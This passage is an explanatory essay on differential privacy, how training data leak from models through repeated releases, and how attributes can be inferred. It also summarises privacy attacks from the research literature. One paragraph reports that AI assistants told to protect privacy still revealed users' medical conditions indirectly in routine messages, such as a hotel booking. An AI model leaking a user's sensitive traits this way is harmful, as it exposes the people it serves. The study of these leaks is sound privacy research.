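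Google Research's *VaultGemma* (2025) announced a model of the same name with 1 billion weights, which it described as the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their privately pre-trained model in September 2026, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software library for private training.

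*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in sequences of 1,024, which makes about 13 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 updates used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch and took part in about four updates overall.

The noise was quite low, with σ = 0.61. Suppose someone knew which batch a sequence would be in if the developers used it, and could see the weights just before and after that update. They could tell whether the sequence was in the batch up to 79 percent of the time. Much of the protection comes from the random choice of batches, because outsiders don't know which updates to look at.

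For the whole run, the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, which is looser than usually advised. Leaving δ aside, a 10 percent suspicion about one sequence could rise to at most 45 percent. The guarantee protects individual sequences, not people or documents. The developers split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By the group rule, a one-sequence document that appears seven times has an ε of up to 14. For a person who appears in 1,000 sequences, ε could be 2,000, which is too large to give any meaningful protection.

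Sinha and colleagues tested how much the model had memorised in practice. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

Differential privacy made the model less capable, about level with ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6 percent for the largest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Google Research also lists less stable training, much larger batches and higher computing costs as drawbacks.

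A clinic would more likely take an existing language model and fine-tune it with differential privacy on its patients' files. The ε then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had already memorised a web page about Ruth's diabetes, private fine-tuning wouldn't erase it.

Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI products too new to be in its original training data. They then gave it titles of such articles, had it write the text, and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real article. The checker found support for 32.9 percent of the claims before fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after fine-tuning without differential privacy. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8, so at ε =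 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing reliable about these subjects. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. For a clinic, false medical claims may matter as much as leaks.

Even if a clinic accepts these drawbacks, its privacy accounting can miss what the model's list of possible diagnoses reveals. Suppose the list gains a rare disease in the month when the first patient with that disease joins. Anyone who compares the old and new lists learns that such a patient has arrived, however much noise went into the weights. In *Differential Privacy in Continual Learning*, Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier released with a list of labels taken directly from the data is not differentially private for any ε and any δ below 1.

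The clinic could instead use a published catalogue of diseases, which doesn't depend on its patients. Or it could choose the list with a differentially private procedure, but such a procedure tends to omit rare diseases. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, it has to omit any disease with fewer than 13 cases at least 99 percent of the time.

### Counting uses instead of months

Suppose the clinic trains privately every month for two years, with ε = 0.5 for each run. If it uses its full list of patients each time, adding new ones as they join, a patient who joined in the first month is in all 24 runs, and basic composition gives a total ε of 12. A patient who joined in month 20 is in only five runs, for a total of 2.5. If the clinic instead trains each month on only that month's new patients, each patient's total is 0.5.

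| Patient and schedule | Runs that use the patient's data | Total ε | Largest factor on the odds | 10% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in month 1, full list every month | 24 | 12 | 163,000 | 99.99% |
| Joined in month 20, full list every month | 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 57.5% |
| Joined in any month, new patients only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15.5% |
| New records only, but the patient returns every month | 24 | 12 | 163,000 | 99.99% |

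The same model, on the same day, therefore comes with different guarantees for different people. Composition counts uses of a person's data, and time matters only if it brings more uses. If Ruth joined in month 1 and the clinic deleted her file after month 6, her total would stop at 3, even if the clinic went on retraining for decades. For someone whose record goes into a single run at ε = 0.5, a budget of 2.2 never runs out, and the formula gives no date at all. (In a model trained without noise, the leak itself can grow after the last use of the record.)

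Tighter accounting would make Ruth's budget last longer without changing what the models leak. If each run's guarantee is close to the Gaussian one described by Dong and colleagues, with ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the total ε for 24 runs is about 2.8 instead of 12. A budget of 2.2 would then last 15 months instead of four.

The last row of the table concerns people like Ruth, who has regular check-ups. Each visit creates a new record, so the clinic can truthfully say that it never uses a record twice, but the records are all hers and many carry the same diagnosis. The problem can also arise within a single run, because under the group rule a guarantee for one visit weakens with each visit she makes that month. A guarantee for single examples gives the weakest protection to the people who contribute the most data, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*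 (2024) points out, and at a clinic those are usually the sickest patients.

User-level privacy avoids this by counting all of a person's data as one record, as Desfontaines recommends. One way is to fill each batch with patients instead of visits, combine each patient's gradients into one, and clip the combined gradient to length C. Ruth then has no more influence than a patient who came once, however often she visits.

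That still protects her for only one run. If her data go into 24 runs with a user-level ε of 0.5 each, her total ε is again 12. Tobaben and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier definition of "lifelong" privacy, which works only if successive datasets share no records or users. To keep Ruth within a budget of 2.2 by basic composition, the clinic would have to stop using her data, including any from later visits, after four runs.

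### What a second snapshot adds

The composed total bounds what an observer with every version of the model can learn. Someone with fewer versions can't learn more than that observer, so the bound still holds for them, but it may be far too high.

Old versions of a published average can reveal more about a person than the latest one. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact average blood sugar of all its patients so far, and 100 new patients join every month, with Ruth in the fifth group. She is one of 1,000 people in the average after 10 months and one of 10,000 after 100 months, so her effect on the latest figure fades. But anyone who kept the averages from months 4 and 5 can use the subtraction that exposed Rick's salary to get the average for her group of 100, where her share stays at 1 percent no matter how much time passes.

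Michel and colleagues proved that, for averages of normally distributed data, the releases just before and after a record's arrival contain all the evidence about whether the record was included. An attacker who has both can detect the record as well after 100 releases as after five, while one who sees only the latest release does worse as releases accumulate. The result assumes that the record goes into just one batch. An observer who missed the release just before Ruth's data arrived can no longer isolate her group by subtraction.

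Comparing versions also works on trained models, though they are much more complicated than averages. Many of the experiments use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be enough to expose a trait. If the clinic trains a model only on diabetic patients, anyone who learns that Ruth is in the data has learned her diagnosis. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, tested models that classify pictures of clothes. Their attacks were 52 percent accurate with a single model, barely better than chance, and 79 percent accurate with an updated version as well.

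Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) ran an early experiment on changed traits in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*. They trained one model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000, and another on loan records to predict whether a borrower would repay. Then they changed one attribute, such as marital status, in one record and retrained from scratch. The attacker knew which record had changed and everything in it except the new value. With access to the models from before and after the change, the attacker tried each possible value in both and chose the one for which confidence in the correct prediction had risen the most. With only the new model, the attacker chose the value that gave the highest confidence in the correct prediction.

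| Change in the record | Success with the new model only | Success with both models | Success by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% | 20% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% | 20% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% | 2% |

The second snapshot helped in every tested case except the change from married to separated. Some of the contrast arises because the attack on the single model was poor. On divorce, that attack did worse than random guessing. It predicted "widowed" or "separated" for 77 percent of people, although only 4 percent of the census records had either value. For the loan records, it predicted Maine or Arkansas every time.

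The South Dakota result is more worrying because 65 percent is far above chance. Only 0.2 percent of borrowers lived there, so a single new one visibly changed the model. A move to New York did not, because many borrowers already lived there. By the same logic, a common condition like Ruth's would be harder to spot than a rare one.

Later attacks need less inside knowledge and recover more. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when a record entered and left the training data. They updated a small language model 80 times, adding and removing 1 percent of its data each time, and recorded its confidence on chosen texts after every update. To learn what additions and removals look like, they trained a separate series of models on their own data and fitted a neural network to the resulting patterns.

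They scored the attack from 0 to 100, giving credit both for finding the periods when a text was in the data and for avoiding false claims. It scored 90 with all the snapshots, 73 with half of them and 48 with a quarter. The last two scores are weak, because a simpler attack that judged each snapshot separately scored about 78 with all of them, largely by counting texts as present nearly all the time. The new attack also worked on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, scoring between 84 and 95 with every snapshot.

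Dates can themselves be sensitive. Fu and colleagues describe a service that trains on its users' recent questions. Someone who falls ill asks about symptoms for a few months and then stops, so knowing when those questions were in the training data reveals when the person was ill. Fu and colleagues also note that companies such as OpenAI let customers query older, dated versions of their models, which makes it easy to collect snapshots.

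An outsider may not have to plan ahead if the clinic fine-tunes a publicly available model, because the public version serves as the "before" snapshot. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack, which runs a text once through each model and compares the probabilities they give to each token.

Suppose, though, that the employer signs up in month 24 and has never seen an older version. If the clinic retrained from scratch that month at ε = 0.5, the guarantee against the employer is 0.5, even though Ruth's total for all the releases is 12. If the clinic continued from the old weights, the new model depends on all 24 runs. Composition alone then gives no bound better than 12, although noise in later training can sometimes reduce the privacy loss from earlier runs. Ruth's diagnosis can therefore be well hidden from a new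 customer even when it is poorly protected from one who has kept every version.

### Why a limit on leakage is not a forecast

Even if the clinic trained privately, used Ruth's record every month and released every version to the employer, her diagnosis might not come out in month 5. After four runs, the total ε is 2.0, and evidence from her record can raise the employer's estimate to at most 45 percent. After the fifth run, the limit rises to 57.5 percent, but the employer's actual estimate might still be 11 percent. If the employer can learn the diagnosis only through her record, the calculation gives a minimum hiding time of four months but no maximum.

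Actual leakage differs between people who have the same ε, because ε has to cover the worst case. Most patients' records affect the model in much the same way as many others, so removing one changes little. Michel and colleagues found that, in their model of DP-SGD, how easily an attacker can detect a record depends on how far its gradient is from the typical one, relative to how much gradients normally vary. A patient with ordinary diabetes and a patient with a disease that only three people in the country have could both be in the clinic's data with a total ε of 2.0, but the second would be much easier to detect.

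Privacy audits give a lower bound on leakage. An auditor picks a test record, called a canary, and runs the training procedure many times, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include the canary. After each run, an attacker examines the released models and guesses whether the canary was included. Let α be the share of runs without the canary in which the attacker guesses it was included, and β the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker guesses it was not.

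The definition of differential privacy has to hold for every set of results, including the set that makes the attacker answer "present". The attacker gives that answer with probability 1 − β when the canary is there and α when it isn't, so

1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − β) / α)

Applying the same argument to the answer "absent" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − α) / β), and the auditor can use the larger bound. For example, if the attacker answers "present" in 30 percent of runs with the canary and 10 percent of runs without it, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1 (ignoring δ). A developer's promise of ε = 0.5 would then be false, perhaps because of a bug in the code. Auditors estimate α and β from a limited number of runs, so they put cautious upper limits on both before using the formula.

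Michel and colleagues audited a simple classifier of clothing pictures they had trained with DP-SGD. They split training into five phases with separate data, released the model after each phase, and put the canary in the last one. The canary was the picture with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates. Each audit used 1,900 rounds, and its lower limits hold with 98 percent confidence.

| Guaranteed upper limit on ε | Lower limit from snapshots | Lower limit from the final model only |
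|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

At ε = 8, the theorem allows a 10 percent suspicion to rise to 99.7 percent. A loss of 0.49 would raise it to about 15 percent. The true worst case is somewhere between the two, and the audit can't show where. The gap may mean that the training leaked little, or that a better attack would have found more. Likewise, the zeros in the last column mean only that one attack on the final model yielded no proof of leakage.

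Other audits have found much smaller gaps. In some settings, Jagielski and colleagues measured leakage within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical bound. Michel and colleagues cite a 2019 study with gaps of 5 to 10 times, and their own gap at ε = 8 is about 16 times. The ratio depends on the model, the data, the attack and the choice of canary, so the clinic has no standard factor for multiplying Ruth's four months.

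The ratio can also change during a single training process. When Michel and colleagues moved the canary from one phase to another, they measured more leakage in later phases with their strongest attack, although every phase had the same ε. They suggest that a record stands out more once the model has stabilized and ordinary examples change it less. If the clinic's models behave the same way, a patient who joins late could be easier to detect than one who joined at the start, even with the same guarantee.

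## Traits that can be inferred from other people's data

Suppose Ruth never becomes a patient of the clinic. Its models don't depend on her data, so her ε is zero however often the clinic retrains them. But her employer has seen her take a certain drug, and 90 percent of the clinic's patients who take that drug have diabetes. The employer enters the drug's name into the model and gets "diabetes, 90 percent". If Ruth's colleagues resemble the clinic's patients, the same guess will be right for about nine in ten who take the drug.

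Inferring a trait from other people's data violates the premise that a model can learn the trait only from its owner's record. The guess improves with more data, but not in the way that privacy loss adds up. If the model estimates the share of diabetics from n patients on the drug, its typical error is √(0.9 × 0.1/n).

| Patients on the drug in the training data | Typical error in the estimated share |
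|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points |

After the first few hundred patients, more retraining hardly changes the employer's confidence, which stays at about 90 percent as long as the drug is all the employer knows. It could jump to 99 percent if the model learned to combine the drug with something else the employer can see, such as Ruth's age or what she eats for lunch. A privacy budget doesn't predict whether or when that will happen.

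Differentially private training would hardly hinder the employer's inference. If the clinic used ε = 0.1 to release the number of diabetics among 10,000 patients on the drug, the usual noise would have a standard deviation of about 14 patients. That would change the estimated share of diabetics by about 0.14 percentage points, less than the sampling error.

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) measured how much a model adds to what an attacker could infer without it. In one experiment, the attacker had partial hospital records from Texas and some complete records of other patients. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients in the partial records who were most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were right.

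| Complete records the attacker has | Without the model | With the model's answers | With the model's inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model, but one with 50 records can use it to double their success rate. Most of the earlier attacks that Jayaraman and Evans examined worked equally well on people outside the training data. Differentially private training didn't remove the risk because the attacks relied on patterns in the population.

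Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy problem, as they did over the North Carolina voters. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* argues that a prediction of ethnicity from name and address isn't about the individual, because the prediction changes if the person moves across the country. Jayaraman and Evans reply that such inferences are harmless "science" only if the attacker already knows the population's statistics. Their table supports them in the case of an employer with no medical data, who could not have made the guess without the clinic's model. To prevent such guesses, the clinic would have to restrict who can use the model or what it answers.

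### Deleting the column

If Ruth does become a patient, she can ask the clinic to remove her diagnosis from her file. The clinic could also delete the diabetes column for everyone. AI fairness researchers call this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and have studied it for years, usually with columns such as sex or ethnicity. It fails because other columns, known as proxies, contain the same information. For example, a person's first name or browsing history can reveal their sex.

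*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the deleted column from the remaining ones. The second model's score is the probability that it ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The clinic could compute this score for diabetes, delete the strongest predictor and repeat until the score was close to 0.5. By then the clinic would probably have deleted the blood tests and prescriptions, which its own model needs to diagnose anything else.

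In some data, such as X-ray images, a trait isn't stored in a column that can be deleted. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), neural networks could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly in all three datasets tested. For age, they scored at least 0.90 in two of the three.

A check for proxies can also miss them. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld age and income from survey and census data and used several standard methods to condense the rest into a few numbers per person. Those numbers never had a correlation above 0.44 with the withheld traits. They then tried a self-organizing map, a large grid of artificial "typical people" that training adjusts to resemble the real ones. The distance between each real person and the nearest typical one had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld trait. One of the standard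 methods keeps only the combinations of answers on which people differ most, so it can discard a trait that shows up faintly in many answers. A clinic that used only the standard methods might have concluded that age was well hidden.

### What language models infer from text

An employer may not need a medical model, because general language models have already learned many links between habits and traits. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to guess people's traits from their posts. On synthetic profiles, all three methods were right 87 to 89 percent of the time across eight traits, including income, occupation and relationship status. The researchers also used 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users, after filtering out comments that directly revealed the answer. Their own method guessed age correctly for 81 percent of users and sex for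 88 percent. The age scoring was generous, because a guessed range counted as correct if it contained the true age. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

The clues were concentrated in a few posts. For a typical Reddit user, the method identified about 3 percent of the comments as evidence. GPT-4o guessed the trait correctly 52 percent of the time from those comments alone, compared with 7.5 percent from the same number of random comments. Ruth could delete the most revealing posts if she knew which ones they were, but the same trait may also show in other posts.

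A model can infer traits without using anything a person has written. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini model identified people's age bracket correctly 41 percent of the time from the adverts they had been shown. Always guessing the most common bracket was correct 21 percent of the time.

These results make it even harder to calculate how long a trait will stay hidden. In 2026, a better model may infer that Ruth has diabetes from a post she wrote in 2020, even though readers learned nothing about her health from that post, she has written nothing since, and nobody has trained on her data.

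AI assistants can give away a trait even when they avoid naming it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave assistants a stored history of a user, including records that pointed to a condition such as diabetes. The assistants then wrote routine messages, such as hotel bookings, and a separate language model tried to guess the condition from each message. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the condition in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But in 16 to 25 percent of cases, it was among the reader's top three guesses for at least one of five messages. (These figures subtract the rate of correct guesses when the history contained no sensitive records.)

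In one example, the assistant arranges a hotel room through a travel coordinator the user knows from work, and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It could have asked whether the room had a fridge without giving a reason. The request draws on the user's own history, but the coordinator can infer diabetes from it because other people with diabetes have similar needs. A filter that searched messages for the word "diabetes" would have let this one through.

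### Protecting one attribute at a time

Differential privacy can be narrowed to single facts about a person, which needs less noise than protecting the whole file. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, define a per-attribute version. If D and D′ differ in h attributes of one person's record, then for every set S of results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(hε₀) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

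Suppose Ruth's file has 100 attributes and ε₀ is 0.1. Changing one attribute can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1, while changing the whole file can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An ordinary guarantee would include only the ε of 10, which looks alarming, and omit the much stronger protection for each attribute.

Privacy loss also adds up more slowly across releases under the per-attribute version. If the clinic publishes one table about prescriptions and another about addresses, each at ε = 0.1, then ε₀ for the pair is still 0.1, because each attribute went into only one table. For tables of counts over d yes-or-no attributes, Ghazi and colleagues found a method in which the number of people needed for a given accuracy grows with log d instead of d.

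But if Ruth's diabetes also affects 11 other fields, such as her prescriptions and blood sugar, the bound for her is 12ε₀, or 1.2, and it still covers only evidence from her own file.

Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, go further and leave some features unprotected. Under their definition, feature differential privacy, neighbouring datasets may differ only in the private features of one record. They give the example of a model that draws cars. Blurring every number plate in the training pictures would teach it to draw unrealistic cars, and protecting each whole picture would add a lot of noise to hide things that aren't secret. Feature differential privacy protects only the plates. In a test with pictures of animal faces, they treated a blurred copy of each picture as public. At ε = 8, this improved a standard measure of image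 quality from 287 to 102 (lower is better).

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that a picture of the Batmobile identifies its owner even without the number plate. Their theorem on attribute inference doesn't prevent this kind of identification, because its bound starts from the success rate of an attacker who knows the public features but hasn't seen the model. If Ruth's drug is public and lets an attacker guess her diagnosis correctly 90 percent of the time, then at ε = 0.1 the theorem limits an attacker who also sees the model to about 91 percent. The model adds at most about one percentage point, but Ruth still has little privacy because her drug already makes her diagnosis easy to guess.

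### Pufferfish privacy

With Pufferfish privacy, the clinic names the fact it wants to protect instead of a record or a column. It chooses a pair of statements, such as "Ruth has diabetes" and "Ruth does not have diabetes". It also lists the probability distributions, θ, that an observer might believe the data came from. These can include correlations, for example that diabetes runs in families. A procedure M meets the definition if, for every θ on the list and every result ω,

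Pr[M(Data) = ω | Ruth has diabetes, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | Ruth does not have diabetes, θ]

and the same holds with the two statements swapped. These probabilities come from the data as well as from the noise, because some datasets are more likely if Ruth has diabetes. By Bayes' rule, an observer who believes θ can't change their odds by more than a factor of e^ε after seeing the result.

This before-and-after comparison, which the inventors of differential privacy avoided, includes evidence about Ruth from her relatives' files as well as her own. Suppose the employer knows that Ruth takes the drug, but θ leaves it uncertain how strongly the drug is linked to diabetes. A model that reveals the link then has a privacy loss for Ruth even if it was never trained on her file.

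Pufferfish therefore seems to offer what Ruth wants, but its guarantee can vanish when the clinic uses the data twice. Bai and colleagues show this with a deliberately perverse procedure. Suppose Ruth has diabetes. The procedure works as follows:

1. It takes the clinic's true dataset, in which Ruth has diabetes.
2. It draws a decoy at random from the possible datasets in which she doesn't, using the probabilities in θ.
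3. It publishes both in full, with the dataset in which she has diabetes on the left and the other on the right.

If Ruth didn't have diabetes, the true dataset would go on the right and the decoy on the left. Either way, the reader sees one dataset with the diagnosis and one without it. The probability of seeing dataset A on the left and B on the right is

Pr[A | Ruth has diabetes, θ] × Pr[B | Ruth does not have diabetes, θ]

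whichever of them is real. The result is equally likely in both cases, so the Pufferfish ε is exactly zero, even though the clinic has just published its true dataset.

When the clinic runs the procedure again, the true dataset stays on the left, but the one on the right changes because the procedure draws a new decoy. The reader can then see which dataset is real and that Ruth has diabetes. If p is the probability of the most likely dataset given either statement, the reader needs at most 1 + 1/(1 − p) runs on average to identify the real dataset. In a clinic with thousands of patients, p is close to zero and two runs are nearly always enough.

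This procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε. If any other patient's record had been different, the dataset on the left would have been different too, so changing one record can make a possible result impossible.

Protecting every patient's diagnosis instead of only Ruth's doesn't help. Bai and colleagues give a second example, shown here with three patients who each have a 50 percent chance of diabetes. Each run of the procedure publishes one of two facts, chosen by a coin flip: which of the other two patients have the same status as Ruth, or whether the number of diabetics is odd or even. Neither fact alone changes the odds for any single patient. But suppose one run shows that the second patient matches Ruth and the third doesn't. Then either Ruth and the second patient have diabetes, or only the third does. If a later run shows that the number is even, it must be Ruth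 and the second patient. Getting both facts takes three runs on average.

In both examples, each run has a privacy loss of zero, so basic composition would predict a total of zero. Its proof multiplies the probabilities of separate results, which is valid for a fixed dataset because each run has its own noise. Pufferfish fixes only the secret, so two results can be related because they came from the same unknown dataset, and this relation reveals Ruth's diabetes.

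Zhang, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition*, study the problem for secrets that someone infers from data, such as a diagnosis based on laboratory results. They prove that the optimal composition bound for differential privacy underestimates the risk when results are related in this way. Dividing the budget by the ε per run gives a minimum hiding time for an ordinary recorded trait, but that minimum can be wrong for an inferable trait with a Pufferfish ε.

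### Average-case privacy

Other definitions fail similarly because they protect typical datasets instead of every possible one. They are attractive because they need less noise. Steinke and Ullman illustrate the danger in *Why Privacy Needs Composition* with two procedures that each look safe.

Suppose the dataset records whether each of 10,000 people has a condition, and each has a 50 percent chance of having it. The first procedure, randomised response, publishes a list that gives each person's true status with probability 55 percent and the opposite with probability 45 percent, so ε is about 0.2. In the second procedure, the user submits a guess at the whole list. If the guess is right for more than 52.5 percent of people, the procedure returns the true dataset; otherwise it returns nothing.

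A user who guesses at random will be right about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. The chance of reaching 5,250, five standard deviations higher, is about 1 in 3.5 million. On its own, the second procedure therefore nearly always returns nothing, which is enough to satisfy an average-case definition. But the list from the first procedure is right about 5,500 times, so if the user submits it as the guess, the second procedure almost certainly returns everyone's true status. Even if the data really were random, they no longer look random to someone who has seen the first result.

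An average-case guarantee can fail even on a single question. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an attacker who already knows many of the target's features and uses them to design the question. Suppose a database holds a million genetic markers and a secret diagnosis for each of 1,000 people, with every marker and diagnosis randomly set to +1 or −1. The attacker gives each marker a weight and asks for a total. The database computes the weighted sum of each person's markers, multiplies it by that person's diagnosis, and adds the results for all 1,000 people.

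If the attacker uses the target's own markers as weights, the target contributes either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. Everyone else's contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 32,000, so the sign of the answer reveals the diagnosis. Noise based on the average case would have a size of about 1,000, far too small to hide the sign. The attack works even though the data fit the assumptions, because the attacker knows more than the definition allows for. A relative's genetic data might be enough for the same attack.

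### Making Pufferfish losses add up

Bai and colleagues also worked out what Pufferfish procedures need if their losses are to add in the ordinary way. Take any dataset D in which Ruth has diabetes. There must be datasets D₁, D₂, … in which she doesn't, with weights β₁, β₂, … that add up to 1, such that for every result ω,

Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) = ω]^β₁ × Pr[M(D₂) = ω]^β₂ × …

The right-hand side contains a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities under the alternative datasets, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. The same weights have to work for every result, and for every procedure the clinic wants to combine.

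The decoy procedure fails this test. From the true dataset D, it can produce the pair (D, B) or the pair (D, C). Among the datasets in which Ruth doesn't have diabetes, only B could have produced the first pair and only C the second. Passing the test would therefore require all the weight to be on B for the first pair and on C for the second.

Bai and colleagues also wanted the conditions to hold after post-processing. They proved that a set with no redundant conditions does this only if each condition puts all its weight on a single alternative dataset. The inequality then has the same form as differential privacy's. A clinic that wants to protect a named secret over many releases therefore still needs something like differential privacy.

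They then show how to get a Pufferfish guarantee from per-entry differential privacy, which protects one attribute of one person, like the per-attribute version above. The clinic picks the b entries in its dataset that are most closely tied to the secret. It then calculates a, the most that all the remaining entries could change the logarithm of an observer's odds. If the procedure has a per-entry parameter of ε_DP, its Pufferfish parameter is at most

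ε_Pufferfish = b × ε_DP + a

Suppose instead that Ruth has an infectious disease, and 12 entries about her and her household are closely tied to it. Everyone else's entries together could multiply an observer's odds that she has it by at most e^0.2, or about 1.2. With ε_DP = 0.05, the Pufferfish parameter is 12 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the clinic makes ten releases from the same dataset, it has to count the 0.2 only once, so the total is 10 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 6.2, instead of the 8 it would get by adding 0.8 ten times.

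The guarantee depends on the clinic's assumptions about how people's data are related. If the clinic has underestimated a by 0.5 for its chosen group, the real parameter for one release may be up to 0.5 higher.

The formula is useful when a secret mainly affects a few entries, as with an illness in a household. It is much less useful for Ruth's diabetes if the employer knows about the drug but not how strongly it is linked to the disease, because every patient on the drug then provides a little evidence about her. With 10,000 such patients, the clinic could include all their diagnoses in the closely tied group, but a total ε of 1 would then require an ε_DP of at most 0.0001. The noise usually added to one count would have a standard deviation of about 14,000, which is larger than the true count of 9,000 diabetics on the drug. That would protect Ruth by hiding the link between the drug and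 the disease that the clinic wants its model to learn.

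## Memorised facts that later training brings back

Suppose the clinic trains an ordinary language model, without added noise, on its January patient files. Ruth's file is among them, so her diagnosis is a recorded trait. In February the clinic deletes her file and keeps training the January model on new patients who have no connection with her. The chance that her employer can get her diagnosis out of the model still changes as training continues, and researchers have measured both increases and decreases.

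### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that data in its output. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise data that nobody manages to extract. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, a probe of a model's inner workings still detected a secret perfectly after edits had suppressed it in the model's answers. But memorisation is hard to identify directly from billions of weights, so researchers usually estimate it by trying to extract training data.

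The extraction rate is the share of a model's stored private facts that a given set of questions brings out. If the clinic's model has stored 200 diagnoses and a tester's questions bring out 10, the rate is 5 percent. Better questions might bring out 60 from the same weights, which would raise the rate to 30 percent.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that how much a model appears to have memorised can depend heavily on how it is tested. They trained language models on data that included chat logs under random usernames. When they gave a model a username and ten descriptions of people, it did little better than chance at picking the right description. When they gave it a description and ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In another test, once a model had seen a person's biography 16 times, an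 attacker who already knew most of it could fill in the missing details almost perfectly. An attacker with only the person's name did much worse. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the result of every such test as a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

A test can also overcount memorised text. A chatbot that repeats a sentence from the user's own question hasn't shown that it memorised anything, and short phrases can match by coincidence. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a 2026 study of copyrighted books, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting matches of only five words. The study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a book, but its questions included detailed plot summaries, from which a good model might rebuild short phrases. It also didn't run the same test on books published after the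 models were trained, which would have shown how many matches came from guesswork. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

An email address or a diagnosis is far shorter than 37 words, so a length rule can't distinguish memory from guessing. The only test left is the comparison with facts the model has never seen.

### How older examples fade

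Traces of a record usually fade if the model isn't trained on it again, which researchers call forgetting. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured it by checking how well a chosen attack worked k steps (updates to the weights) after the model was last trained on an example.

In one experiment, they trained a speech-recognition model on data with secret test phrases and then removed the phrases. They ranked each true phrase among all the phrases they might have used, according to how well the model predicted it, and calculated

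exposure = log₂(number of possible phrases) − log₂(rank of the true phrase)

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The phrases started with an exposure of 14, which puts the true phrase in the top 1 in 16,000 candidates. After 10,000 more training steps, exposure had fallen to 5.6, or the top 1 in 50. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, only slightly higher than for phrases the model had never seen. In a small language model, exposure fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps.

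Repeated and unusual examples faded more slowly. In an image classifier, examples seen ten times in one batch were easier to detect 20,000 steps later than examples seen once were after 200 steps. A patient with a rare disease and many appointments could therefore stay exposed for much longer than a typical patient.

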